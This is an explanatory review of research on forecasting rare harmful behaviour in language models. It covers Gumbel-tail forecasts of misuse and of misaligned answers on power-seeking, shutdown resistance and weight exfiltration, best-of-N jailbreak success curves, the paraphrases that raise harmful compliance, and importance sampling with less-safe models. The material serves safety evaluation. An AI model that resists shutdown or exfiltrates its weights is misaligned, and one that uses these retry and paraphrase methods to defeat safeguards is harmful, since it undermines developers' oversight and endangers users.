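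Forty-one questions were about power-seeking, 33 about self-preservation and 33 about self-exfiltration, which means moving the model's weights or other important information to an outside location. Each question offered one misaligned option and one acceptable option, such as resisting a temporary shutdown or accepting it so that updates could go ahead. The elicitation probability was the probability of choosing the misaligned option, and a forecast estimated the highest value that any system prompt would produce for a given question.

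The average absolute error was 0.05 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.12 for the baseline, a comparison featured in Anthropic's website summary. But the average includes many easy cases, where a system prompt in the evaluation set had already made the misaligned option more likely than not. In those cases, the highest probability in deployment would usually lie between 0.5 and 1, and a developer would already know about the problem. On the remaining questions, the error was 0.14 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.18 for the baseline, a reduction of about a fifth instead of more than half.

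The researchers also put questions into random groups of ten and forecast summary scores for each group, such as the average probability of a misaligned answer. The two methods were about equally accurate on these scores. The Gumbel-tail method had an absolute error of 0.07 and a log error of 0.10, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for the baseline.

The Gumbel-tail method had a much clearer advantage in forecasting how many system prompts would make the misaligned option more likely than not. Its log error was 1.05 (a factor of 11), compared with 4.10 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use. For example, the tests did not measure whether a model that picks the option to resist a shutdown would resist one if it could.

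### Choosing a model to write attacks

Jones and colleagues also tried using the forecasts to plan red-teaming, the search for inputs that provoke harmful behavior. A tester with a fixed budget can have a cheap model write many attacks or an expensive one write fewer. The cheap model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the expensive one was the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. The tester saw 100 to 1,000 queries from each model and had to predict which model would find the query with the higher elicitation probability.

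The forecasts picked the better model in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right in 54%, or about 20 fewer settings. Many of the 223 settings reused the same queries with a different budget or price, so the results are far from independent. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100. The website summary gives this figure, but Jones and colleagues don't say how many settings it covers or how often always choosing the same model would have been right in them.

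The forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so when they extrapolated to more queries. For the same budget, the cheap model's forecast has to cover 10 to 100 times as many queries as the more expensive model's, so this bias probably favors the cheap model.

### One sentence as a stand-in for harm

Most of the misuse tests forecast the probability that a model would produce one specific sentence. A model could give the same dangerous information in thousands of other ways, and none of them would count. Angell and colleagues criticize this choice for that reason, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The forecasts therefore can't be used to estimate the risk that a user gets harmful instructions, which could be many orders of magnitude higher.

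The proxy may also rank queries wrongly. A query that asks for a one-line answer could make the fixed sentence fairly likely, while a query that leads the model to write a detailed guide could make that sentence almost impossible. The second query is more dangerous but would get the lower score. Since the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores, it could fit a line to the queries most likely to produce the sentence's wording. In that case, a straight tail for the sentence would be only weak evidence that the tail for harm is also straight.

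Angell and colleagues ran a test without this proxy. They took 309 harmful requests, had another model write 25 paraphrases of each, and estimated the probability that a judge would rate a response to each paraphrase as harmful. From a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases, they predicted the chance that at least one of n queries from the other 70% would have a probability above a given threshold. They report that the predictions were reliable.

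But this was a much easier task than forecasting from a small evaluation set to a large deployment. The test used about 2,300 queries to predict results on about 5,400, and a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both sets. The researchers also used the measured distribution directly, without fitting a tail, so the approach assigns zero probability to any query worse than the worst one measured. The test is therefore better evidence for the harm estimates than for extrapolation. The small test on Claude 3.5 Haiku is still the closest thing to a trial of the Gumbel-tail method on harmful responses in general.

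### From 90,000 queries to billions

Jones and colleagues suggest that their method could forecast deployments of billions of queries because this requires only "slightly more extrapolation" on the log-log plot, but their tests don't support that description. With 1,000 evaluation queries, a deployment of 90,000 is about 100 times larger than the range of the fitted points, and a deployment of a billion is a million times larger, so the line has to hold about three times as far on the plot.

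The longest extrapolation to new queries was from 100 to 90,000, a factor of 900. Jones and colleagues say that generating the millions or billions of queries needed for a full-scale check would cost too much. That is true for billions, but ten million should be feasible on a small open model, because computing the probability of a fixed sentence takes only one pass. Such a test would extend the check by about another factor of 100 and show whether the line begins to bend.

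The queries were also unusually uniform. For each substance, the same model wrote all of them from the same instructions, and the evaluation and deployment sets were random samples of these queries. Real users make much more varied requests, and attackers change their approach when one fails.

The forecasts have no uncertainty ranges, so a developer can't tell whether a particular one is among the 72% that were within a factor of ten of the true value or among the large misses. The best available substitute is the 72% figure, which suggests allowing at least a factor of ten in each direction and expecting the true value to fall outside that range more than a quarter of the time. This figure applies only to the models, substances and sizes in the experiment.

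### Tests by other researchers

No one appears to have published a replication of the misuse or multiple-choice tests, on either the original models or newer ones. Part of the reason may be that the experiment on hazardous material is hard to repeat. Schwarzer and Niekum describe it as closed-source and say that replicating it would require releasing potentially dangerous material.

Work on newer models has mostly estimated rare behaviors by other means. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For those two, they estimated how often each model writes extremely long responses to artificially constructed prompts. They found the rare cases by searching in stages for more and more extreme responses, without fitting a line, and they warn that their results do not estimate how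 often the behavior occurs in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another way to measure small probabilities and suggests that its estimates could serve as inputs to the Gumbel-tail method.

Schwarzer and Niekum's test on toxic user prompts is the closest independent check of the forecast itself. The forecast underpredicted the worst case for all eleven models, which came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, both released in 2025. With 44 evaluation prompts, and at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The smallest factor came from a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and the largest from one with 27 billion, but there was no steady trend with size across the eleven models.

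These results are not directly comparable with those on Claude, because the evaluation sets were less than half the size of the smallest that Jones and colleagues used, and the factors describe each model's worst case instead of its average. But Schwarzer and Niekum also varied the size of the evaluation set for one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, using a larger collection of prompts and ten times as many deployment prompts as evaluation prompts each time. On average, the forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000. The tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues found is therefore not a reliable safety margin for developers.

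## What attack success curves predict about further attempts

Many attackers want one particular thing and ask again when the model refuses, rather than searching many different queries for the most dangerous one. Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, automates this by retrying a refused request with random variations, up to N times. The attack success rate at N is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. This rate can only rise as N grows, so a test with a few attempts per request understates what an attacker with thousands of attempts can get.

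For most of the models they attacked, Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate followed a simple curve. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, write it as

−log(attack success rate at N) = a × N^(−b).

The constants a and b are positive and vary by model and by whether the attack uses text, images or audio. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −b, so an evaluator can fit the line to a small number of attempts and extend it to a large number.

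When the success rate is close to 1, its −log is nearly equal to the unbroken share, meaning the share of requests for which every attempt so far has failed. At a success rate of 95%, for example, −log is 0.051 and the unbroken share is 0.05. The curve therefore implies that, once attacks have succeeded on most requests, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unbroken share by the same factor, which is about 2.5 when b = 0.4.

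### Why the average falls more slowly than any single request

This pattern is odd because no individual request follows it. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the elicitation probability averaged over the random variations, then the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−Np). This chance decays exponentially, which is eventually much faster than any power law. For a request with p = 0.01, the chance that every attempt fails is 37% after 100 attempts but only 0.004% after 1,000.

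Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on data from Hughes and colleagues, which covered 159 harmful requests and versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. As attempts increased, the failure rate fell exponentially for each request, while the average over all requests followed a power law for every model but one. The exponential is almost guaranteed mathematically, because independent attempts with a fixed chance of success always produce one, so the power law must come from differences between requests.

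Three invented requests show how. The table gives the chance that each is still unbroken, and the average of the three.

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | about 0% | about 0% | 0.005% | 0.002% |

Up to 1,000 attempts, the average falls slowly because each time an attack succeeds on an easier request, a harder one remains. Then it drops sharply because there is no fourth request. A power law can continue forever only if there are always harder requests, in the right proportions.

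Those proportions follow from the rule of thumb that, after N attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with p below 1/N. If the share of requests with p below some level shrinks as the b-th power of that level, the unbroken share shrinks as N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove the exact version, which is that the average unbroken share follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild technical conditions, only if it is. When b is below 1, this density rises without limit as p approaches zero, so a substantial share of requests must have success probabilities very close to zero.

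The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, whose success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack succeeded on every request to this model within the allowed attempts. No extremely resistant requests remained to slow the average, so the curve fell as in the last row of the table.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the other models had the right kind of tail: benchmark builders deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and researchers pay more attention to results that form clean power laws. Neither reason has much to do with the model being tested, so an exponent measured on one list of requests may not predict results on another, even for the same model and attack.

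### A worked example, and the opposite tail

The Beta distribution is a convenient description of how p varies between requests. It covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β, with density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Near zero this behaves like p^(α−1), so α is the exponent of the power law. The exact share of requests unbroken after N attempts is

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)],

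where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, attempts succeed 9% of the time on average. The share of requests still unbroken is 59% after 10 attempts, 26% after 100, 11% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. By 10,000 attempts, the share is very close to 1.69 × N^(−0.4), where N is the number of attempts. About 12% of requests have a per-attempt success probability p below 1 in 1,000, and they make up nearly nine tenths of those still unbroken after 1,000 attempts.

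The easier requests have no effect on this part of the curve. About 70% of requests in the example have p above 1%. If a change to the model made all of them succeed on every attempt, worst-query risk would rise to 1, but the share of requests unbroken after 1,000 attempts would still be 11%. If the developer instead made the most resistant 10% of requests impossible to break, the attack success rate could never exceed 90%, but worst-query risk would not change.

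Success curves at large N therefore depend on the lower tail of the distribution, the requests on which attempts are least likely to succeed, whereas worst-query risk depends on the upper tail, where attempts are most likely to succeed. The Gumbel-tail method fits its line to the upper tail, and evidence that one tail is regular is not evidence about the other. A model with a lower success rate after one attempt can also have a higher worst-query risk. Suppose one model never complies with half of all requests and complies with the rest in 5% of attempts. Its attack success rate is 2.5% after one attempt and levels off at 50%, and its worst-query risk is 0.05. Suppose a second model complies in 90% of attempts at one request in 100, and in one attempt per 1,000 at the others. Its attack success rate is 1% after one attempt but above 99.9% after 10,000, and its worst-query risk is 0.9.

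### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Estimating each request's p as the fraction of its attempts that succeed can make the forecast too low, because a request with no successes gets p = 0 and is treated as permanently safe. In the worked example, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts at each request would see no successes for 26% of requests. The forecast success rate at N = 1,000 would be about 74%, when the true rate is 89%.

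Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating the distribution of p without first fixing a value for each request. For any α and β, they can calculate how likely each count of successes is, averaged over all the values p might have. This is the Beta-binomial distribution. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, and then apply

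unbroken share at N = unbroken share at n × (n/N)^α,

where n is the number of attempts already made per request. In the worked example, the 26% unbroken at 100 attempts gives a forecast of 10.5% at 1,000, against a true value of 10.6%.

The paper tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using all twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, the forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts had an average absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple estimate above. The 1.66 figure is the average of the twelve errors in the paper's main results table, though its introduction gives 1.25 and a later passage gives 1.8. When only 40 of the requests were used for the fit, the average error rose to 2.9 points.

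This is good accuracy for a tenfold extrapolation, though the simple estimate is a weak baseline because it fails for a known reason. Errors in percentage points also look small when attacks eventually succeed on nearly every request. In one of the twelve combinations, the true success rate was 98.7% and the forecast was 96.4%, an error of 2.3 points. But the forecast share of requests on which attacks had still not succeeded was 3.6%, nearly three times the true 1.3%. That difference matters to a developer who wants to know how many requests will continue to resist attack, rather than just whether attacks will eventually succeed on most of them.

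The forecast success rate was too low in nine of the twelve combinations, too high in two and exact in one. The combinations are not independent, because the two judges covered the same attacks and models, but the pattern suggests that real success rates rise somewhat faster than a Beta distribution predicts.

Feng and colleagues also derive confidence intervals, which the forecasts of worst-query risk lack. For a benchmark of 159 requests with 100 attempts each and the α and β of the worked example, their formula gives α a standard error of about 0.05, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.5. If 26% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, this range implies that 8% to 13% will be unbroken after 1,000 and 2.6% to 6.6% after 10,000. These intervals assume that the distribution is a Beta, so they don't account for error in the shape of the curve.

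The formula from Feng and colleagues implies that risk grows slowly with more attempts when α is small, although they write that it grows quickly. If 26% of requests are again unbroken after 100 attempts each, an attacker needs about 6,400 attempts per request to reach a 95% success rate when α is 0.4, and about 410,000 when α is 0.2.

### Spending attempts where they matter

Giving every request the same number of attempts is wasteful when the forecast depends on the requests that are hardest to break. A request that breaks on 25% of attempts and one that breaks on 75% are both almost certain to break within 1,000 attempts, so measuring the difference between them doesn't improve the forecast. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, therefore use dynamic sampling. Each new attempt goes to the request with the fewest successes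 so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest attempts, which shifts the sampling budget toward requests that are harder to break.

They support this with a calculation that assumes the evaluator knows every p. To minimize the variance of a simple estimator, the number of attempts on each request should be proportional to the square root of p × (1 − p)^(2N−1), which is highest at p = 1/(2N). For a forecast of 1,000 attempts, the most useful requests to test are therefore those where an attack succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts. The evaluator doesn't actually know p, but dynamic sampling shifts the budget roughly toward those requests. It then fits the same Beta-binomial distribution, which can handle a different number of attempts for each request.

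Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 harmful requests, mathematics problems or programming problems. They used an average of one to 100 attempts per item to predict success rates for up to 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. They report that the method of Schaeffer and colleagues, adapted to make the same forecasts, consistently predicted success rates that were too low for large numbers of attempts.

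Straight-line regression did worst and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. But the regression formula printed in the paper makes the success rate itself a power of N. The 2024 curve from Hughes and colleagues applies the power law to −log of the success rate, so it can never exceed 100%. The regression's failure is therefore weak evidence against that curve.

The clearest error figures come from an artificial test that was too easy. Kazdan and colleagues drew 64 success probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, allowed 256 attempts in total and forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The mean squared error was 0.000017 for the Beta-binomial fit with equal attempts per problem and 0.000006 with dynamic sampling. The older method had an error of 0.030, or a typical miss of 17 percentage points, so it did badly even on this test. But with uniform probabilities, only about one problem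 in 1,000 should still have no success after 1,000 attempts. Always guessing 100% would have an expected mean squared error of at most 0.000009, so the new method's low errors don't show that it forecasts well.

Dynamic sampling has a clearer advantage when attacks on some requests never succeed. In another artificial test, half the problems had p = 0.3 and half had p = 0. With equal attempts per problem, the fit could not easily distinguish impossible problems from difficult ones, and it predicted too many successes. Concentrating attempts on the problems with no successes corrected the overestimate much sooner. All these methods assume that p stays fixed from one attempt to the next, so they do not cover attackers who learn from failures.

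### Four curves that agree up to 100 attempts

Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve at large N, and measurements at small N do little to settle the question. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the power law has no fixed exponent. It models p as log-normally distributed across requests. The lower tail of a log-normal distribution is thinner than any power law, so extremely resistant requests are scarcer than a Beta distribution implies. On logarithmic axes, the unbroken share bends steadily downward, and its local exponent grows roughly in proportion to log N.

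Biroli writes that Halder and colleagues (2026) report a different departure, in which a power law turns into exponential decay beyond some number of attempts. The success rate could instead level off below 100%, because filters or hard refusals might make some requests unbreakable, as Feng and colleagues note. Kazdan and colleagues point out that a slowly declining component can be too small to notice at first but still dominate at large N, so a fit to early data gives the wrong exponent.

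The table continues the worked example with four distributions chosen to match at 10 and 100 attempts. Each entry is the share of requests for which no attempt has yet succeeded.

| Distribution of p | 10 attempts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, fixed exponent | 59% | 26% | 11% | 4.2% |
| 5% never break, the rest follow a Beta | 59% | 26% | 12% | 7.5% |
| Log-normal, drifting exponent | 59% | 26% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
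| Beta with a minimum p of 0.0003, turning exponential | 59% | 26% | 7.9% | 0.2% |

At 10,000 attempts, the largest predicted share of unbroken requests is more than 30 times the smallest. At 100 attempts, the four curves differ by far less than the sampling error of a 159-request benchmark, which is about 3.5 percentage points. The first-attempt success rate is 16% for the log-normal and 9% for the Beta, but that difference comes from the easiest requests and is no guide to the hardest. Forecasts of how many requests will remain safe therefore can't be trusted. For a developer, it may matter more that all four curves imply a persistent attacker breaks more than 90% of these requests within 10,000 attempts.

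Biroli tested the log-normal account on 400 harmful requests with two small open models, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Biroli fitted the distribution using up to 100 variations of each request and checked the forecasts using 10,000. Beyond the range of the fit, the predicted share of requests still unbroken was typically within a factor of 1.2 of the measured share for both models. Forecasts from the Beta distribution were off by factors of about 1.7 for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger. Under stricter judging, the log-normal forecasts remained at least as accurate, and they also stayed accurate on requests left out of the fit.

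The measured local exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of leveling off. The early rise is weak evidence against a fixed exponent, because a Beta distribution also produces a rising exponent until N is well above β. But a fixed exponent cannot explain the continued rise. That rise also fits the errors that Feng and colleagues found, since an exponent that keeps rising would make Beta forecasts of the success rate too low.

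But the extrapolation was less ambitious than the jump from 100 to 10,000 suggests, because Biroli sampled 300 responses to each of the 100 variations. The fit therefore used 30,000 responses per request, three times as many as the check. The experiment tested whether results from a few variations carry over to many, not whether an evaluator with only 100 responses per request could forecast 10,000 attempts. For the smaller model, the Beta and log-normal forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Beyond that, fewer than one request in 1,000 was expected to be unbroken, which is less than half a request on a list of 400. The result for the larger model is stronger, because the forecasts diverged while many requests were still unbroken.

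Most of the experiments also used variations that require access to the model's internals. A smaller experiment with ordinary changes to the text supported the same general form but gave different parameter values. No one appears to have repeated the comparison on a large commercial model, so the drifting exponent is best supported for small open models under random retries.

### When the benchmark runs out of hard requests

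A sudden change from a power law to exponential decay can come from the benchmark alone. With a finite list of requests, the average is a sum of finitely many exponentials, one for each request. Once every other request has almost certainly broken, the unbroken share is approximately

(1 − p of the hardest request)^N / number of requests,

which is purely exponential. The three invented requests reached this point well before 1,000 attempts. On a longer list, it comes roughly when N exceeds 1/p for the hardest request.

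Biroli found this pattern in the Qwen data. For the smaller model, under the more lenient of two judges, even the hardest of the 400 requests succeeded at least 90 times in 10,000 attempts. The list therefore began to run out of hard requests at around 100 attempts, and the local exponent rose sharply from about 2 to around 100. When Biroli recalculated the curve from random subsets of the requests, larger subsets followed the bending log-normal curve for longer before breaking away. A real change in how the model responds to repeated attempts would occur at the same N regardless of the list's length.

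The subset test is good evidence about the Qwen data, but it didn't use the results from Halder and colleagues, so it doesn't prove that the crossover they reported has the same cause. It also suggests that Llama 3 8B might be an exception because of the list of requests used. The attack succeeded on all 159, and a longer list might have included harder requests that kept the curve closer to a power law.

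Errors by the judge can create a similar effect. If it wrongly flags a share ε of harmless responses as harmful, every request has a measured success probability of at least ε, which multiplies the unbroken share by (1 − ε)^N. A false-alarm rate of 3 in 10,000 is enough to turn the Beta curve in the first row of the previous table into the exponential crossover in the last row. Even if the model never produced a harmful response, a judge with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would make 63% of requests appear broken after 1,000 attempts.

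In the Qwen experiment, many of the recorded successes may have been judge errors. The lenient judge flagged 4.4% of responses, while the stricter one flagged only 0.3% of the same responses. In a blind audit of the smaller model, human reviewers found that 14% of the responses flagged by the lenient judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the stricter judge. Under the stricter judge, no response to five of the requests was flagged in 10,000 attempts, and the crossover in Biroli's fitted curve came at about 20,000 attempts instead of 100.

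An evaluator can check for the first problem by repeating the fit on random halves of the benchmark and seeing whether the bend moves. Checking for the second requires a person to review the successes on the hardest requests, where a few false alarms can determine the whole forecast.

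## Measuring a rare response with a less safe version of the model

Attack success curves describe a whole list of requests. For a single request, the elicitation probability can be so small that the behavior never appears in thousands of responses, and counting examples then gives an estimate of zero.

Angell and colleagues found that such requests are common. They gave 313 undisguised harmful requests to five safety-trained open models. They took one greedy (temperature 0) answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

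| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, this is a rise from about 5 requests to about 232. Judge errors may explain some of the increase, because one wrongly flagged answer in 10,000 is enough for a request to count. The models' ranking also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B in tests with few samples, but more after about 1,000 samples per request.

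The experiment used more than 3 million answers per model but was still too small to measure the rarest cases reliably. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing no harmful answer in 10,000 samples.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing responses from the proposal model, where the behavior is common, and reweighting them. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y to the query, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal model gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge decides that y shows the behavior and 0 if not. After k responses y₁, …, yₖ from the proposal model, the estimated elicitation probability is

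(1/k) × [ h(y₁) × P(y₁)/Q(y₁) + … + h(yₖ) × P(yₖ)/Q(yₖ) ].

The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the weight of a response. If the proposal model writes a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original model does, each sample of that answer counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. The evaluator can compute both probabilities exactly by multiplying the probabilities that each model assigns to the response's tokens.

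The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions. The proposal model produces y with probability Q(y), so the average contribution of one sample is the sum, over all possible responses, of Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y) × h(y). Q(y) cancels and leaves the sum of P(y) × h(y), which is the original model's elicitation probability. The estimate is unbiased for any proposal model that gives nonzero probability to every harmful response the original model could write.

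Suppose a model refuses a request 99.99% of the time and otherwise gives one of two harmful answers, only one of which opens with a warning. The true elicitation probability is one in 10,000. The table shows two invented proposal models.

| Response | Original model | Proposal A | Weight under A | Proposal B | Weight under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | not needed | 50% | not needed |
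| Harmful, with warning | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 49.99% | 0.00004 |
| Harmful, no warning | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.01% | 0.8 |

Under proposal A, every harmful response has the same weight, 0.0002. If 50 of 100 responses are harmful, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100, or 0.0001, which is the true rate. The number of harmful responses varies by about 5 from run to run, so the standard error is about 10%. Plain sampling from the original model would need about a million responses to be that accurate.

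### When the proposal model is a bad match

Proposal B also gives harmful answers half the time, but almost always with a warning. In 99% of runs with 100 responses, the answer without a warning never appears and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In the other 1%, it appears, usually once, and its weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to about 0.008, 80 times too high. The average over many runs is still correct, but a single run is unlikely to be close.

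The evaluator would see no sign of a problem in a typical run. The run would produce about 50 harmful responses, all with the same weight, and the usual formula would give a standard error of about 10%.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide the variance of the estimate into two parts. Relative to the square of the true probability, it is

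(1/k) × [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ],

where r is the share of the proposal model's responses that show the behavior. D is the chi-square distance between the two models' mixes of harmful responses, and it is zero when the proportions match. Proposals A and B both have r = 0.5, but D is zero for A and about 3,200 for B. Proposal B would need about 640,000 responses for a 10% standard error, which is not much better than the million for plain sampling. Making the proposal model misbehave more often therefore isn't enough. It also has to misbehave in the same ways as the original.

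Long responses make this harder because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the original model gives each token a probability 5% higher than the proposal model does, a 200-token response has a weight of about 17,000. Yang and colleagues also point out that the proposal model rarely writes the responses with the largest weights, so a limited sample can look stable while missing most of the true probability.

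### Keeping the proposal close to the original

Angell and colleagues make their proposal model by shifting the original model's internal activations as it writes, a method called activation steering. It needs no retraining, and they can adjust the strength of the shift. A stronger shift produces more harmful answers, but the answers are less like those the original model would give.

The researchers can limit the mismatch in two ways. They can mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, which caps the ratio for each token. They can also use the altered model to generate only the first few tokens of a response and the original model to generate the rest. Each token from the original model then has a ratio of exactly 1, so only the first few tokens affect the weight.

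To choose the settings, the researchers sampled responses to a tenth of the requests from many versions of the altered model. They looked for the version most likely to write the harmful responses in that sample, giving more weight to responses that the original model was also likely to write. For all five models, the chosen version had a lower error than versions with other steering strengths. But the researchers then used a single version for every request, and it may not have matched the original equally well on all of them.

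### A saving of 10 to 20 times

Most estimates from 1,000 proposal model responses per request were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Their check can't go much lower than that. An estimate from 10,000 responses is either zero or at least one in 10,000, and the researchers left out the requests with an estimate of zero. If a request's true probability is one in 100,000, plain sampling gives zero about 90% of the time, and the request is left out. Otherwise, sampling usually gives one in 10,000, which is ten times too high.

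The researchers also report much smaller estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. I don't put much trust in these. A badly matched proposal model usually gives an estimate that is too low, as in the example above, and 10,000 plain samples are too few to distinguish a probability of 5 in a trillion from 1 in a million.

They also tested the method on sycophancy, where a model agrees with users to please them, and hallucination, where it makes up facts. Neither fault needs a harmful request. For each fault, they tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20 leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of a nonexistent tree octopus. A response counted if the judge gave it at least 50 out of 100 for both the fault and coherence.

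Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two faults. But the questions were chosen to provoke the faults often enough for plain sampling to provide a reference. These tests therefore don't show how well the method works on ordinary questions, where Angell and colleagues expect the rates to be negligible.

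### The same request in different words

Because the estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could measure how much a request's wording matters. They used the 25 paraphrases of each request from their forecasting test. xAI's Grok-3 wrote the paraphrases, which were not meant to make the requests more persuasive. It refused to paraphrase four requests related to biosecurity.

Paraphrasing a request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 0.19 with the worst paraphrase. The estimate rose from about one in 8 million to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from one in 5,000 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B.

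Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect in these comparisons, and the very low starting values may be underestimates. The researchers also checked the worst paraphrases by plain sampling, which has neither problem, drawing 100 responses to each of 100 of the requests. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

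Each wording of a request has its own elicitation probability. An evaluation set with only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the danger, even if the evaluator measures every probability perfectly. Attackers may also have more success trying a few ordinary rewordings than repeating a single one.

This also matters for the forecasting test, which used a random 30% of the paraphrases (the evaluation set) to predict results on the other 70% (the deployment set). The chance that all 25 paraphrases of a request landed in the deployment set is about one in 7,500, so there is a 96% chance that the evaluation set included some version of every request. Splitting the data by request would have been a much better test.

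Even on this easy split, there is a 70% chance that the most dangerous paraphrase is in the deployment set, where a forecast without a fitted tail cannot predict it. Such a forecast can still be accurate for lower thresholds that many paraphrases exceed, but developers need it least in those cases.

### Extrapolating from a blend of two models

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri proposed Logit Path Extrapolation, which doesn't require access to model weights. The method blends the original model with a less safe variant, measures how often the behavior occurs in blends where it is common, and extends the trend to the original model.

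Before choosing a token, a language model gives each candidate a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. The blended score is

α × (original model's score) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's score).

The blend is the less safe model at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. The logarithm of the compliance rate (the share of responses that go along with the harmful request) fell roughly in a straight line as α increased, as long as the rate was not close to 1.

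The procedure starts near the original model, at α = 0.95, and moves toward the less safe one in steps of 0.05, sampling 10 responses at each step. When at least half of the responses at a step comply, it turns back toward the original model, sampling up to 100 responses per step, until a step has no compliant responses. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extends it to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

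For example, suppose 30% of responses comply at α = 0.40 and 3% at α = 0.55. Each increase of 0.15 divides the rate by ten, and three more increases lead to the original model, so the estimate is 30 in a million. If there were 100 responses at α = 0.55, this estimate depends on just three compliant ones. Two would have given an estimate of about 6 in a million, and four about 95 in a million. The real procedure fits more points, which reduces this error but does not remove it. It also includes a step in the fit only if at least one response complied, so the measured rates at the rarest steps tend to be too high, and so does the estimate.

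### A 30-fold saving in ranking requests

Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B and a variant that no longer refuses. From the 200 harmful requests in their benchmark, they kept those for which the original model had never complied in 100 responses. They divided these into requests with at least one compliant response in 100,000 and requests with none, then measured how well Logit Path Extrapolation and plain sampling could tell the two groups apart. Logit Path Extrapolation did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses.

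Their measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a random request from the group with some compliance gets a higher estimate than a random request from the group with none. It depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too high. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the requests that deserve more attention, and does not show that the estimated rates are right.

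The method also beat a simple version of importance sampling, in which Pernice and Aranguri drew responses directly from the less safe variant. They left out the mixing, handover and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights, so the result doesn't show which approach is better when both are done well.

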